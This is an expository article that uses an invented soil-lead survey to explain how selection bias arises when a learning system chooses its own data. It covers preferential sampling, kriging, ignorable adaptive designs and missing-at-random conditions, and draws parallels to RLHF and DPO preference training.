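# Bias when a learning system chooses where its own training data comes from

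## What a sample stands for, and what changes when the learner picks it

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and many of them also influence which examples they get. A recommender system collects clicks only on the items it displayed. A classifier with a small labelling budget can send the cases with its least certain predictions to human experts. A language model in training writes the answers that people then compare. Such data reflect both the world and the rule that selected them, so anyone who ignores the rule may draw false conclusions about the world.

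*A Look into the Problem of Preferential Sampling* (Vedensky, Parker and Holan, 2022) compares two literatures on this problem that developed mostly separately. Survey statisticians study samples in which a person's chance of selection is related to the answer that person would give. Spatial statisticians study preferential sampling, in which the places measured depend on the quantity being measured. A small invented example will introduce the vocabulary.

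### A survey of lead in soil

Suppose a town has 10,000 gardens and an old lead smelter. The soil contains 400 milligrams of lead per kilogram in the 2,000 gardens nearest the smelter and 50 in the other 8,000, so the average over all gardens is 120. The town council does not know these figures. It wants to estimate the average and can pay for 40 soil samples.

The target population is the full set of cases, with their frequencies, that an estimate should describe. Here it is the 10,000 gardens, each counted once. The estimand is the exact quantity the council wants to learn, which is the average over those gardens, 120. An estimator is a procedure for turning data into a guess at the estimand, and the simplest one is to average the 40 readings. Kim and Santacatterina (2026), in *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice*, note that students often confuse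 the unknown distribution, the target value and the estimator. This is easy to do because in simple problems all three are called "the average".

Somebody has to choose the estimand, because "a dataset does not determine its own estimand" (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026). The same 40 samples could be used to estimate the town average, the share of gardens above a legal limit, or the lead in one untested garden.

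The sampling distribution of the data is the set of frequencies with which cases enter the data set. If the council draws 40 addresses by lot, these frequencies match the target population, and about 8 of the 40 gardens will lie near the smelter. A particular draw might include only 6 such gardens, giving an average of about 103, or 10, giving about 138. These errors fall on both sides of the true average and shrink as the sample grows. If the surveyor instead goes looking for contamination and takes 30 of the 40 samples near the smelter, the average is 312.5, and it would still be 312.5 with ten times as many samples in the same proportions.

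Statistical bias is the gap between an estimator's average result, over many repetitions of the survey, and the estimand. For this surveyor it is 192.5. The term does not imply prejudice. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) defines bias with respect to an estimand, so a data set is not biased on its own. If the council had wanted the average near the smelter, the surveyor's 30 samples there would have served it very well. But the council's question is about the target population, which *Estimation and Inference on Treatment Effects Under Treatment-Based Sampling* (2017) labels P, and the distribution that its observations represent is a different one, labeled Q.

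The bias is sometimes easy to correct using a covariate, a recorded feature of each case that helps explain the measurement, such as the garden's zone or its distance from the smelter. If the surveyor recorded the zone, the council can average each zone separately and weight the averages by the town's true proportions: 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 50 = 120. But suppose soil varies within each zone, and the surveyor picked gardens with sickly plants without recording the plants' condition. The sampled gardens then have worse soil than their neighbours in the same zone, and reweighting the zones cannot correct for that difference.

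The choice of sites can also do harm even when the surveyor records everything. Suppose that, instead of two zones, lead halves with every kilometre from the smelter, from 400 at the fence to 200, 100, 50 and then 25 at four kilometres. An analyst fits a straight line to the readings by maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that a model with given parameter settings assigns to the observed data, and maximum likelihood picks the settings that make it largest. (With bell-shaped measurement errors, this gives the least-squares line.) Samples at 0, 1 and 2 kilometres produce a line that drops by 150 per kilometre and reaches minus 217 at four kilometres, which is impossible. Samples at 2, 3 and 4 kilometres produce a much flatter line, which predicts 171 at the fence, where the true value is 400.

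Every reading in both surveys was correct. The error comes from the line, which is a misspecified model, meaning that no setting of its parameters can match the true process. A curve with an adjustable starting level and halving distance would recover the truth from either set of samples. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) summarises the general result, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000. Given enough data, standard maximum likelihood finds the right answer for a correct model wherever the inputs fall, whereas for a misspecified model it finds the best fit for where the training data lie, which can differ drastically from the best fit for the target population. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the same account for medical prediction and recommends that, when the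 model is too rigid, the training cases that best represent the target get extra weight.

### Gaussian processes and kriging

The council would also like a map with a value for every garden, tested or not. A Gaussian process is a probability model for such an unknown surface. It gives the values at any finite set of places a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The model is fully defined by a mean and a covariance function, which describes how strongly the values at any two places vary together. Usually, values at nearby places are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens with distance. Kriging is prediction with such a model. It is named after Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, and the French mathematician Georges Matheron developed its theory in the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers developed much the same method under the name Gaussian process regression. *Kriging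 and Gaussian processes* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares the two and translates between them.

The prediction at an untested garden is the mean plus a weighted sum of the readings' differences from the mean. For example, if the mean is 120, the only reading is 320, and the correlation between the two gardens is 0.6, the prediction is 120 + 0.6 × 200 = 240. The variance, which measures the remaining uncertainty, falls to 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent, of what it was before the reading. With many readings, the weights also account for how close the samples are to each other, so two samples taken side by side count for little more than one. Measurement noise lowers the weights.

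Far from every sample, the weights on the readings approach zero and the prediction approaches the mean. The council usually has to estimate that mean from the same samples. If the surveyor favoured high-lead sites, the estimated mean will tend to be too high, and so will the map's predictions in the places nobody visited. Kriging can reduce this effect because it gives less weight to crowded samples, but it cannot remove it in general. The effect also doesn't show up in the stated uncertainty. Once the covariance function is fixed, Mohammadi's formula for the prediction variance with a known mean depends on the positions of the sites, but not on the readings or the surveyor's reasons for going there.

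The invented town has a real counterpart. In 1997 researchers measured lead in moss at 63 sites in Galicia, Spain, and a second survey in 2000 covered 132 sites on a regular grid. The 1997 sites are concentrated in the north, where lead was lower according to *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment* (2025). Vedensky and colleagues ask whether a difference between the two surveys reflects a change in the lead or only a change in where it was measured. The usual spatial likelihood models the readings but not the choice of sites. Vedensky and colleagues show that this omission is legitimate when the sites are independent of the lead surface, which is one case of what statisticians call ignorable selection.

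### Preference training

Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people like. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard sequence. Engineers first train the model on good example answers. The model then receives a prompt, a question or instruction, and writes two responses, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the engineers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Almost always they link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model:

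P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A a 73 percent chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95 percent. Maximum-likelihood training raises the score of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

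The next stage is policy training. A policy is a rule, usually with some randomness in it, for choosing an action in a given situation, and a language model is a policy whose actions are responses. The engineers adjust the policy to raise the score of its responses, minus a penalty for differing from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the kind of responses the reward model was trained on, where its scores are accurate.

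Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, skips the separate reward model. Under the best policy for the penalised objective, the probability of each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential function of the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. Solving for the reward gives β × log(the policy's probability of writing the response ÷ the reference model's probability), plus a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and train the language model on the human choices directly. With β at 1, a policy that is twice as likely as the reference to write A, and half as likely to write B, implies an 80 percent chance that people prefer A. DPO still fits a reward, as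 Lambert stresses, but the reward is now inside the language model.

The terms from the soil survey apply loosely here. Human preference corresponds to the unknown surface, and the compared pairs to the sampled gardens. The Bradley-Terry model can be misspecified, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce those choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the model is misspecified, the fit depends on how often each pair is compared, just as the straight line depended on where the surveyor dug.

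The target population is harder to name than the gardens on a town's list, because no such list exists for the prompts that users will send next year. Even for a single prompt, the engineers must decide whether the responses that matter are those of the model before training or after it. They must also choose the estimand. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) separates two things that the same comparisons could be used to estimate: the best response to each prompt, and the probabilities that the ideal penalised policy would give to all responses. In Kang's analysis of a fixed data set, the expected loss on the best-response criterion falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, while the known guarantee for the full policy improves only in proportion to one over that number. Kang's result requires the true reward to lie within the fitted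 class, so it does not cover a misspecified reward model.

### Three ways a learner picks its data

In online learning, a system picks its data by acting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes this loop for reinforcement learning, where the current policy's actions produce new experience that is used to improve the policy. Suppose the town digs up gardens wherever its current map shows the most lead, and tests only the soil it removes. If the map wrongly marks a garden as clean, the town may never test it, and the error can stay on the map permanently.

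In active learning, the learner chooses which labels to request. The council could next sample the garden where the kriging variance is largest, or one where the predicted lead level is close to the legal limit. With a fixed covariance function, the first choice depends only on the positions of earlier sites, while the second also depends on the lead levels measured there.

Preference training adds a third way, because the model writes the responses that people compare. In Kang's offline version, the reference model writes all the responses, people compare them, and the data set is closed before the fit begins, so the fitted model has no effect on it. In the online version, the current policy writes the responses for each round. After people compare them, the engineers refit the reward on all the comparisons collected so far, and the updated policy writes the next round's responses. A style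 of answer that an early reward model scored too low may become so rare that people have little chance to correct the score.

Practice is often somewhere in between. Lambert describes contracts under which human comparisons arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and counts 14 stages of collection for Meta's Llama 2. Strictly, on-policy data are responses written by the current version of the model being trained, but Lambert notes that people who collect preferences use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

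Engineers have good reasons to let the model write its own comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that offline methods are limited by the information in their original data set, while an online learner can use its first batch to make the next one more informative.

A learning system's choice of data can bias what it learns because it picks new data using its current estimate of what it wants to know, much like the surveyor who tends to pick sickly plants. But that estimate comes from data already on file, and engineers can also record the selection rule and the probability it gave to each case, which may help them correct the bias. Survey statisticians normally have those probabilities, but Vedensky and colleagues observe that map-makers rarely do.

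## Preferential sampling: the definition and its effect on a map

The surveyor who picked gardens with sickly plants, without recording their condition, got an average that no reweighting of the zones could correct. *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling* (Diggle, Menezes and Su, 2009) defined this kind of sampling, and most later work on maps has adopted its definition. A journal of the Royal Statistical Society published the paper in 2010.

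The definition needs three symbols. S is the hidden surface, here the true lead level at every point in the town, written as a difference from the overall mean. X is the set of locations where somebody took a measurement. Y is the set of measurements, each of which equals the mean, plus the value of S at that location, plus an independent error. Square brackets stand for "the distribution of", so [S, X] is the joint distribution of the surface and the locations. Sampling is preferential whenever

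[S, X] ≠ [S][X],

which means that the surface and the locations are statistically dependent. Imagine a map that shows the sampled gardens as dots but leaves out the readings. If S and X are independent, nobody can learn anything about the lead from that map. If the surveyor followed sickly plants, a crowd of dots is a sign of lead and a blank area is a sign of clean soil.

Whether sampling is preferential doesn't depend on the surveyor's motives. If a surveyor looks for lead by following a hunch unrelated to where the lead is, the sampling is non-preferential. A surveyor who stays close to the main roads without trying to find lead still samples preferentially if traffic left lead there and the analyst has no record of where the roads run.

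A town has only one surface of lead concentrations, and Diggle and colleagues admit that without independent repetitions of the surface, it is hard to say which part of its variation is random. As a working rule, they treat as random whatever variation the available explanatory variables fail to capture. Gelfand and Shirota (2019), in *Preferential sampling for presence/absence data and for fusion of presence/absence data*, also treat the sampling locations as random, even when somebody chose them deliberately. They accept that, as a consequence, whether S and X are independent depends on the models the analyst uses for each.

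### What does not count as preferential sampling

**Uneven but independent sampling.** Diggle and colleagues call a design uniform if, before sampling, every location is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose the council takes 30 of its 40 samples in the east of the town because its laboratory is there, and the laboratory's location is unrelated to lead levels. The design is far from uniform, but S and X are independent, so standard kriging remains valid, though the map will be less precise in the west.

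Sampling can also be preferential when each site's chance of selection does not depend on the surface. Shirota (2026), in *Unidentified prediction-risk rankings under spatial sampling with fixed inclusion probabilities*, uses an example with four candidate sites, of which the surveyor measures two. In one version, when the value at site 3 is high, the surveyor is more likely to measure sites 1 and 2 or sites 3 and 4, and less likely to measure sites 1 and 3 or sites 2 and 4. Every site belongs to one favoured pair and one disfavoured pair, so its chance of selection is exactly one half whatever the surface looks like. Yet the choice of sites 1 and 2 is evidence that the value at site 3 is high.

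**A recorded covariate that drives both.** Suppose the council samples more heavily near the smelter, where there is more lead, and records each garden's distance from it. Once the model includes distance correctly, S is only the variation that distance leaves unexplained, and the locations may well be independent of that. Diggle and colleagues write the general case with a variable U that influences both S and X, which are independent of each other once U is known:

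[X, S | U] = [X | U][S | U].

An analyst who has U can adjust for it, check that little dependence remains, and then use standard methods. Without U, the dependence stays in the data and the sampling is preferential. In most real cases, the recorded covariates capture only part of U, so some dependence remains. Vedensky and colleagues describe a 2012 simulation of pollution monitoring by Gelfand and colleagues, in which adding population density to the model as a covariate removed little of the bias.

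Suppose residents report sickly plants, mostly where lead is high, but the council ignores the reports and tests soil on a regular grid. The locations of the reports, X, depend on the lead levels, S, but the readings, Y, come from places fixed in advance. Diggle and colleagues, who take this case from a 1996 paper by Stephen Rathbun, write the joint distribution as [S][X | S][Y | S]. Summing over every possible X leaves [S][Y | S], the ordinary model. Ignoring the reports is therefore valid, though it wastes the information they contain about the lead. The problem arises if the council takes its readings where the sickly plants were reported, because the sampling locations then depend on S. A close parallel in medicine is the difference between measuring patients at scheduled visits and measuring them whenever they turn up.

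Using earlier readings to choose later sites does not by itself make sampling preferential, as *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman* (2015) points out.

### The simulation

To measure the damage, Diggle and colleagues generated artificial surfaces on a square with sides of length 1. Each surface was a Gaussian process with mean 4 and variance 1.5, and its correlation faded almost to nothing at a distance of about 0.6. They took 100 error-free readings from each surface, estimated the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, and used kriging to predict the value at one test point near the centre, (0.49, 0.49). They repeated this 500 times for each of three designs:

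- In the random design, every location in the square was equally likely.
- In the preferential design, sites were more likely to fall where the surface was high, with a preference strength, β, of 2.
- In the clustered design, the computer placed the sites by the same preferential rule, then discarded the surface that had attracted them and took the readings from a new, independent surface.

The table also includes a second, milder simulation. Each entry is an approximate 95 percent interval for the bias or root mean square error, so it shows the uncertainty remaining after 500 repetitions, not the spread of individual predictions.

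| | Random | Preferential | Clustered but independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation, bias | −0.014 to 0.055 | 0.951 to 1.145 | −0.048 to 0.102 |
| First simulation, root mean square error | 0.345 to 0.422 | 1.387 to 1.618 | 0.758 to 0.915 |
| Second simulation, bias | 0.003 to 0.042 | −0.134 to −0.090 | −0.018 to 0.023 |
| Second simulation, root mean square error | 0.202 to 0.228 | 0.247 to 0.292 | 0.214 to 0.247 |

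In the first simulation, preferential sampling raised the prediction by about 1.05 on average, which is 86 percent of the surface's standard deviation. The root mean square error was about 1.5, larger than the 1.22 that would have come from guessing the true mean of 4 every time without using any readings.

The clustered design tests whether clustering alone causes the bias. Its sites are as clustered as the preferential ones, because the same rule placed them, but the clusters fall on both high and low parts of the new surface, and the bias interval includes zero. The root mean square error was about twice that of the random design, since 100 clustered sites leave large parts of the square unmeasured, but those errors went in both directions. The predictions were too high on average only when the clusters sat on the high parts of the surface being measured, so the dependence between the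 site locations and that surface must have caused the bias.

### Why the estimated mean is too high

In the preferential design, the density of sites at a location is proportional to exp(βS). Over the whole region, the values of S follow a bell curve proportional to exp(−s²/2σ²), where σ² is the variance. Among the sampled locations, this curve is multiplied by exp(βs), which keeps its width the same but moves its centre up by βσ². With β at 2 and a variance of 1.5, the shift is 3, so in a very large region the readings would average 7 when the true mean is 4. The actual excess is smaller in a small square, which contains only a few areas of high S and little ground where the values reach that level.

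Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*. As the region grows much larger than the distance over which the surface is correlated, ordinary least squares recovers the effect of every covariate correctly despite the preferential sampling. Only the intercept, the baseline level, is wrong, and its error is the covariance between the surface and the logarithm of the sampling density at the same place.

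Maximum likelihood removes only part of the excess, because giving less weight to clustered high readings does not supply the missing low ones. In one simulation by Lu and colleagues, the true mean was 1 and the shift in a large region would also have been 1, but the maximum likelihood estimate averaged 1.39.

The error distorts the map most in places far from every sampling site, where kriging falls back on the estimated mean. Under this kind of sampling, that mean is too high and the true values in those places tend to be below average, so the map is likely to overestimate them.

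*Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment* reports nearly the same experiment, with β set to 1 and predictions at 40,000 points per surface. In its example map, ordinary kriging agreed with two corrected methods where sites were dense but predicted too high a value in a sparse area. Kriging's average root mean square error fell from 0.785 with 100 sites to 0.361 with 800 sites in the same square, because the extra sites fill in the gaps. Surveying a larger region at the same density would not reduce the error in this way, since the intercept error that Lu and colleagues derive stays the same as the region grows.

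A second source of error remains even when the true mean and covariance are known. The correct prediction uses [S | X, Y], which is proportional to [S][X | S][Y | S(X)], where S(X) means the surface's values at the sampled sites. The term [X | S] does not cancel when X depends on S. It lowers the prediction in blank areas, because sites would probably have fallen there if the surface had been high. Ordinary kriging leaves this term out, and *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment* describes kriging's predictions as suboptimal even with the true parameter values. Diggle and colleagues attribute the prediction bias to the parameter estimates, and mistakenly write that with known parameters the correct prediction has the standard Gaussian form whether or not sampling is preferential.

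### Why the variogram is too low

Kriging also needs to know how quickly the surface changes with distance, and map-makers usually look at this through the variogram. For two places x and x′ a distance u apart, it is

V(u) = ½ Var{Y(x) − Y(x′)}.

The variogram is low at short distances, because nearby readings are similar, and normally rises until it levels off at the total variance of a reading. Its height just above zero distance is the variance of the measurement error, which geostatisticians call the nugget. To estimate the curve, an analyst takes every pair of sites, halves the squared difference between the two readings, and averages the results for pairs about the same distance apart. For example, two gardens with readings of 320 and 300 contribute 200.

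Diggle and colleagues found that this estimate was close to the true curve under the random and clustered designs but far too low under the preferential design. Most of the preferential sites were on high ground, so they covered a narrower range of the surface's values, and two readings from the same hill differ less than two readings the same distance apart in the square as a whole. In effect, the estimand had changed to how much two places differ given that the surveyor chose both. The preferential estimates also varied much less between repetitions than those from the clustered design, so an analyst could easily mistake them for accurate ones.

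A low variogram makes the map look more certain than it should, because the kriging variance is proportional to the variance of the fitted process. Vedensky and colleagues, summarising the same paper, list underestimated standard errors alongside the prediction bias.

This second distortion is less general than the first. The exponential rule shifts the bell curve of sampled values without narrowing it. In a large region, it raises both readings in a pair by the same amount, so the shift cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. Lu and colleagues prove that the ordinary variogram estimate then converges to the true curve. Even on a unit square, their variogram-based fits under the 2010 model put the surface's variance within 3 percent of the truth, while standard maximum likelihood put it 16 or 17 percent too low. Relative to the surface's spread, their sampling preference was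 less than half as strong as in the 2010 simulation, and their surfaces had shorter-range correlation. The severe bias that Diggle and colleagues found probably reflects a strong preference in a square with room for only a few hills.

### A weaker preference

Diggle and colleagues took the settings for their second simulation from a model they had fitted to the 1997 survey of lead in Galician moss. β was −2.198, so places with low values were more likely to be sampled and the bias was negative, at about −0.11. The root mean square error was about a quarter higher than under random sampling, compared with about four times as high in the first simulation.

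They give two reasons for the smaller differences between designs. One is measurement noise, which made up about 30 percent of the variance of a reading. The other is a weaker preference, which they measure by β times the surface's standard deviation. Ignoring the sign, that product is about 0.8 here and 2.4 in the first simulation. (The paper prints 3 for the first, which is β times the variance.)

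However, part of the drop in bias is due to a change of scale, because the second surface varied much less than the first, with a standard deviation of 0.37 compared with 1.22. Measured in standard deviations, the bias fell from 0.86 to about 0.3, roughly a third of its earlier size, while in raw units it fell to about a tenth.

### Tests for preferential sampling

An analyst with a single survey can't compare it with a random one, but can look for signs of preferential sampling in how the readings relate to the spacing of the sites. *Detecting dependence between marks and locations of marked point processes* (Diggle, Ribeiro and Schlather, 2004) bases two tests on this relationship. The null hypothesis is that the readings come from a random surface independent of the sites. The tests use E(h), the average reading at a site that has another site a distance h away, and V(h), the variance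 of those readings. If the null hypothesis holds and the surface has the same statistical properties everywhere, both quantities are the same at every distance. If the sites cluster where the surface is high, readings at sites with close neighbours will be unusually high, so E(h) will be higher at short distances.

These curves vary partly by chance, so the analyst fits an ordinary geostatistical model, simulates many data sets from it under the null hypothesis, and checks whether the observed curve differs clearly from the simulated ones. In 2007, Yongtao Guan and David Afshartous proposed an alternative that needs neither the model nor the simulations. They divide the region into blocks and treat the blocks as roughly independent repetitions. This requires a lot of data, and their application had 4,358 observations. Diggle and colleagues add that any of these tests can be applied, at least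 approximately, to the residuals from a regression to check whether a recorded covariate has accounted for the choice of sites.

A test that finds no dependence does not prove that the sites were chosen independently of the surface. In a subtler version of the four-site design, Shirota makes the choice of pair depend on the surface while the chosen sites and their readings keep exactly the same distribution as under purely random selection. No test that uses only those data can detect the dependence or its direction, however often the surveyor repeats the survey on new surfaces. A correction that reduces the prediction error under one selection rule increases it under the opposite rule. Shirota proves that such cases exist but does not claim that they are common or that the difference in error is large. Readings from additional sites, chosen independently of the surface, might make the dependence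 and its direction detectable.

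## When the choice of data can be ignored

Learning systems usually choose new data by looking at the data they already have. Read literally, the 2010 definition makes nearly all of them preferential samplers, because the earlier readings depend on the surface, and so do any sites chosen from those readings. Yet an analyst can often ignore how the sites were chosen and still get the right answer. Michael Chipeta and Peter Diggle explain why in their *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, a reply to a paper about where to add new measuring sites.

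They concern adaptive designs, in which a rule applied to the data already recorded determines later data points. In a simplified version of the town, gardens come in neighbouring pairs, and both gardens in a pair contain the same amount of lead, either 400 or 50. One pair in five is contaminated, so the true average is still 120. The council knows all of this except the share of contaminated pairs, p. It picks 30 pairs at random and tests one garden in each. If the reading is 400, it also tests the neighbour.

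In a typical draw, 6 of the first 30 readings are 400. The council makes 6 follow-up tests and ends up with 12 readings of 400 and 24 of 50, which average about 167. This average is too high because the follow-up tests always go to contaminated gardens.

Suppose an analyst estimates p by maximum likelihood. Each contaminated pair contributes a factor of p, whether the council tested one garden or both, because the first reading determines the second. Each clean pair likewise contributes 1 − p. The likelihood is therefore p⁶(1 − p)²⁴, which does not involve the rule for follow-up tests. It is largest at p = 0.2, so the estimated town average is 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 50 = 120.

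### The two-stage factorisation

Chipeta and Diggle prove the general result for a design with two batches. X0 and Y0 are the sites and readings of the first batch, X1 and Y1 are those of the second, and S is the hidden surface. The joint distribution of everything is

[S, X, Y] = [S] × [X0 | S] × [Y0 | S, X0] × [X1 | S, X0, Y0] × [Y1 | S, X0, Y0, X1].

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any two-stage design. The factors follow the order of events: there is a surface, the council picks its first sites, reads them, picks further sites, and reads those.

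Two of the five factors describe choices. If the first batch is non-preferential, [X0 | S] is just [X0]. If the council picks the second batch by applying a rule to the first sites and readings, then

[X1 | S, X0, Y0] = [X1 | X0, Y0].

The surface still influences where the second batch goes, but only through readings that the analyst also has.

The analyst never sees S, so the likelihood of the data is an integral over all possible surfaces. Neither of the simplified factors contains S, so both move outside the integral:

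[X, Y] = [X0] × [X1 | X0, Y0] × ∫ [S] [Y0 | S, X0] [Y1 | S, X0, Y0, X1] dS.

The integral is the ordinary geostatistical likelihood, which an analyst would use if the council had fixed every site in advance. The selection part adds the same amount to the log-likelihood at every setting of the mean and covariance function, so it does not change which setting maximizes the likelihood. The same argument applies to each additional batch.

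Chipeta and Diggle add that leaving out the selection part may be inefficient, depending on the selection rule. For example, a consultant who already knew how quickly lead levels change with distance might have spaced the sites accordingly. The spacing would then be evidence about the covariance function, but the ordinary likelihood would not use it.

Chipeta, Terlouw and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys*, give the same derivation. They acknowledge that the sites and the surface are not independent in an adaptive design, but describe the two as independent given the readings. More exactly, each new batch of sites is independent of the surface given the earlier sites and readings. Earlier data therefore play the same role as a recorded covariate, and sampling is preferential in the harmful sense only if the sites and the surface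 remain dependent after the analyst accounts for both earlier data and recorded covariates.

Their paper also shows the advantage of an adaptive design. In simulations with 100 sites on a square, they placed 30 sites in advance and then added the rest one at a time wherever the prediction variance was largest. The average prediction variance was 0.24, compared with 0.33 for a design fixed in advance. They planned to use the approach for monthly malaria surveys around a wildlife reserve in Malawi, adding sites in batches because visiting one household per trip would be inefficient.

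### Missing at random

The argument closely resembles an older one about missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes values to be missing. The test result for an untested garden is also a missing value, and Sugden and Smith (1984), in *Ignorable and informative designs in survey sampling inference*, describe unsampled units as missing by design.

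Data are missing at random if, given the observed values, the probability of the pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. Handcock and Gile (2010) point out in *Modeling social networks from sampled data* that the name is misleading, because the gaps may be strongly related to the missing values as long as the observed data explain the relationship. In the town, every untested neighbour of a tested garden is clean, so the gaps are not random in the everyday sense. The data are still missing at random because the reading next door fully accounts for the council's decision not to test a garden.

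Rubin's other condition is that the parameters of the selection process are distinct from those of the data, so that knowing one set does not narrow down the other. The consultant's spacing rule violates this condition. When both conditions hold, an analyst can ignore the selection process in likelihood and Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believed about the parameters beforehand. Rubin showed that no weaker general conditions guarantee correct inferences.

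Handcock and Gile tested the result on a fully known network, the working relationships among 36 partners in a New England law firm. Their simulated survey interviewed two partners, then everyone those two worked with, then everyone that second group worked with. They ran it from 629 of the 630 possible starting pairs, leaving out the one in which neither partner had any collaborators. From each sample they estimated seven features of the network, such as the tendency to work with people in the same office, using a likelihood that left out the selection process. The average error of each estimate was less than 1 percent of its value in the complete network, and the root mean square errors were between 1 and about 5 percent. However, earlier work had found that the model fit this network adequately, so the test does not show what happens with a poor model.

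### Four premises

The result depends on four premises:

1. The first batch was not preferential.
2. Every later choice used only recorded data, apart from pure chance.
3. The analysis includes all the data that the selection rule used.
4. The model for the surface and the readings is correct.

Suppose the surveyor already knows the hot spots and picks the first 30 pairs from memory instead of by lot, and 18 of them are contaminated. The council then follows its rule exactly. The likelihood is p¹⁸(1 − p)¹², the estimated share is 0.6 and the estimated average is 260. The follow-up tests cannot correct the bias from how the first 30 pairs were chosen.

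A preferential first batch can also lead to a poor choice of where to measure next. *Optimal Design in Geostatistics under Preferential Sampling* (Ferreira and Gamerman, 2015), the paper that prompted the comments, describes a simulated surface with 12 sites concentrated where its values were high. An analysis that allowed for the preference and one that ignored it recommended different places for a thirteenth site. With one site or the other added, ordinary kriging predicted the whole surface with an average squared error of 1.84 for the site that allowed for the preference and 2.33 for the site that ignored it. These figures come from a single simulated surface, so they illustrate the effect but don't show its usual size.

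**A choice based on unrecorded information.** After its 36 tests, the council has money for 4 more. The surveyor tests four new pairs where residents have mentioned sickly plants, but records nothing about the plants. All four pairs are contaminated. The likelihood becomes p¹⁰(1 − p)²⁴, and the estimated average rises to 153.

*A semiparametric Bayesian approach to epidemics* (2021) shows that selection is ignorable when the data come from tracing the recorded contacts of known patients. Its counterexample is data collected only at hospitals, when people who have mild symptoms and recover quickly never go there. Whether such a person enters the data depends on the length of an illness that nobody recorded, so the analyst has to model the selection. *Estimating Hidden Population Size using Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2012) shows that selection must also be modeled in surveys where participants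 recruit one another, because in its model the probability of the observed sample depends on characteristics of people who never joined it.

Watson, Zidek and Shaddick (2019), in *A General Theory for Preferential Sampling in Environmental Networks*, found that over several decades officials tended to remove monitoring sites in the least polluted places from an air-pollution network in the United Kingdom. The design was adaptive if the officials relied only on past readings that the analyst also has, but preferential if they also used unrecorded local knowledge of pollution. It can be hard to tell which, because a map of the surviving sites could look the same in both cases.

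A program that picks sites by applying a formula to stored readings satisfies this premise automatically, but human institutions rarely do. James Zidek observes in *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman* that real site selection involves committees, guidelines and the distance to highways. Still, Watson and colleagues cite an earlier discussion in which the statistician Dawid noted that the designers of a network cannot know the surface before they measure it. They know something related to it, like the sickly plants, and somebody could record that.

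Suppose the council discards its first 30 readings as a trial run, so the analyst receives only the 6 follow-up readings, all of them 400. If the analyst leaves out the selection rule, the likelihood is p⁶, which is largest at p = 1, so the estimated average is 400. The same 6 readings did no harm when the analyst also had the readings that prompted them.

Sugden and Smith prove that a design can be ignorable for the sampler, who knows everything that went into it, but not for an analyst with only part of that information. This can easily happen when one organisation collects the data and another analyses them. Suppose a sampler divides firms into size classes, draws a set number from each class, and tells the analyst only the classes of the sampled firms. The analyst can ignore the design if the sampler built the classes to contain fixed numbers of firms. If the sampler used fixed size limits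 instead, the analyst doesn't know how many firms each class contains and cannot ignore the design.

A wrong model can still produce a wrong estimate. Suppose the analyst has all 36 readings but treats neighbouring gardens as independent. Each reading then counts separately, the likelihood is p¹²(1 − p)²⁴, and the estimated average is 167, the same as the simple average. The council followed the rules and the analyst kept all the data, so the error comes entirely from the assumption about neighbours. Active learners with misspecified models have the same problem.

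### Ignorable selection and biased averages

Even when all four premises hold, the simple average of the 36 readings is still 167. The way the data were chosen can then be ignored in calculations based on the likelihood of a correct model, but not in an average that counts every reading equally. This is one reason averages from online learning can be biased.

Rubin drew this distinction in his paper. For inferences about repeated surveys, which include any claim about bias, he required the data to be both missing at random and "observed at random", which means roughly that the pattern of gaps does not depend on the observed values either. The council's follow-up tests violate the second requirement because they depend on observed values.

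Chipeta and Diggle write the integral in their factorisation as [Y | X], the distribution of the readings given the sites. Taken literally, this is not quite right for an adaptive design, because the sites can reveal something about the readings. If the council tested both gardens in a pair, the first reading must have been 400, and the integral does not account for this. The integral still gives the correct likelihood for the parameters, but it does not describe how the readings would vary across repeated surveys that ended up with those same sites.

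Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that statisticians had been using the term for two different conditions. One concerns only the pattern of missing data that occurred, and the other concerns every pattern that could have occurred. Suppose a council tells its surveyor to follow a hunch if all 30 first readings are low. If some readings are high, the surveyor never uses that instruction, and the data meet the narrower condition, which is enough for a Bayesian analysis of those data. A claim about repeated surveys needs the broader condition, because it also covers surveys in which the surveyor would follow the hunch.

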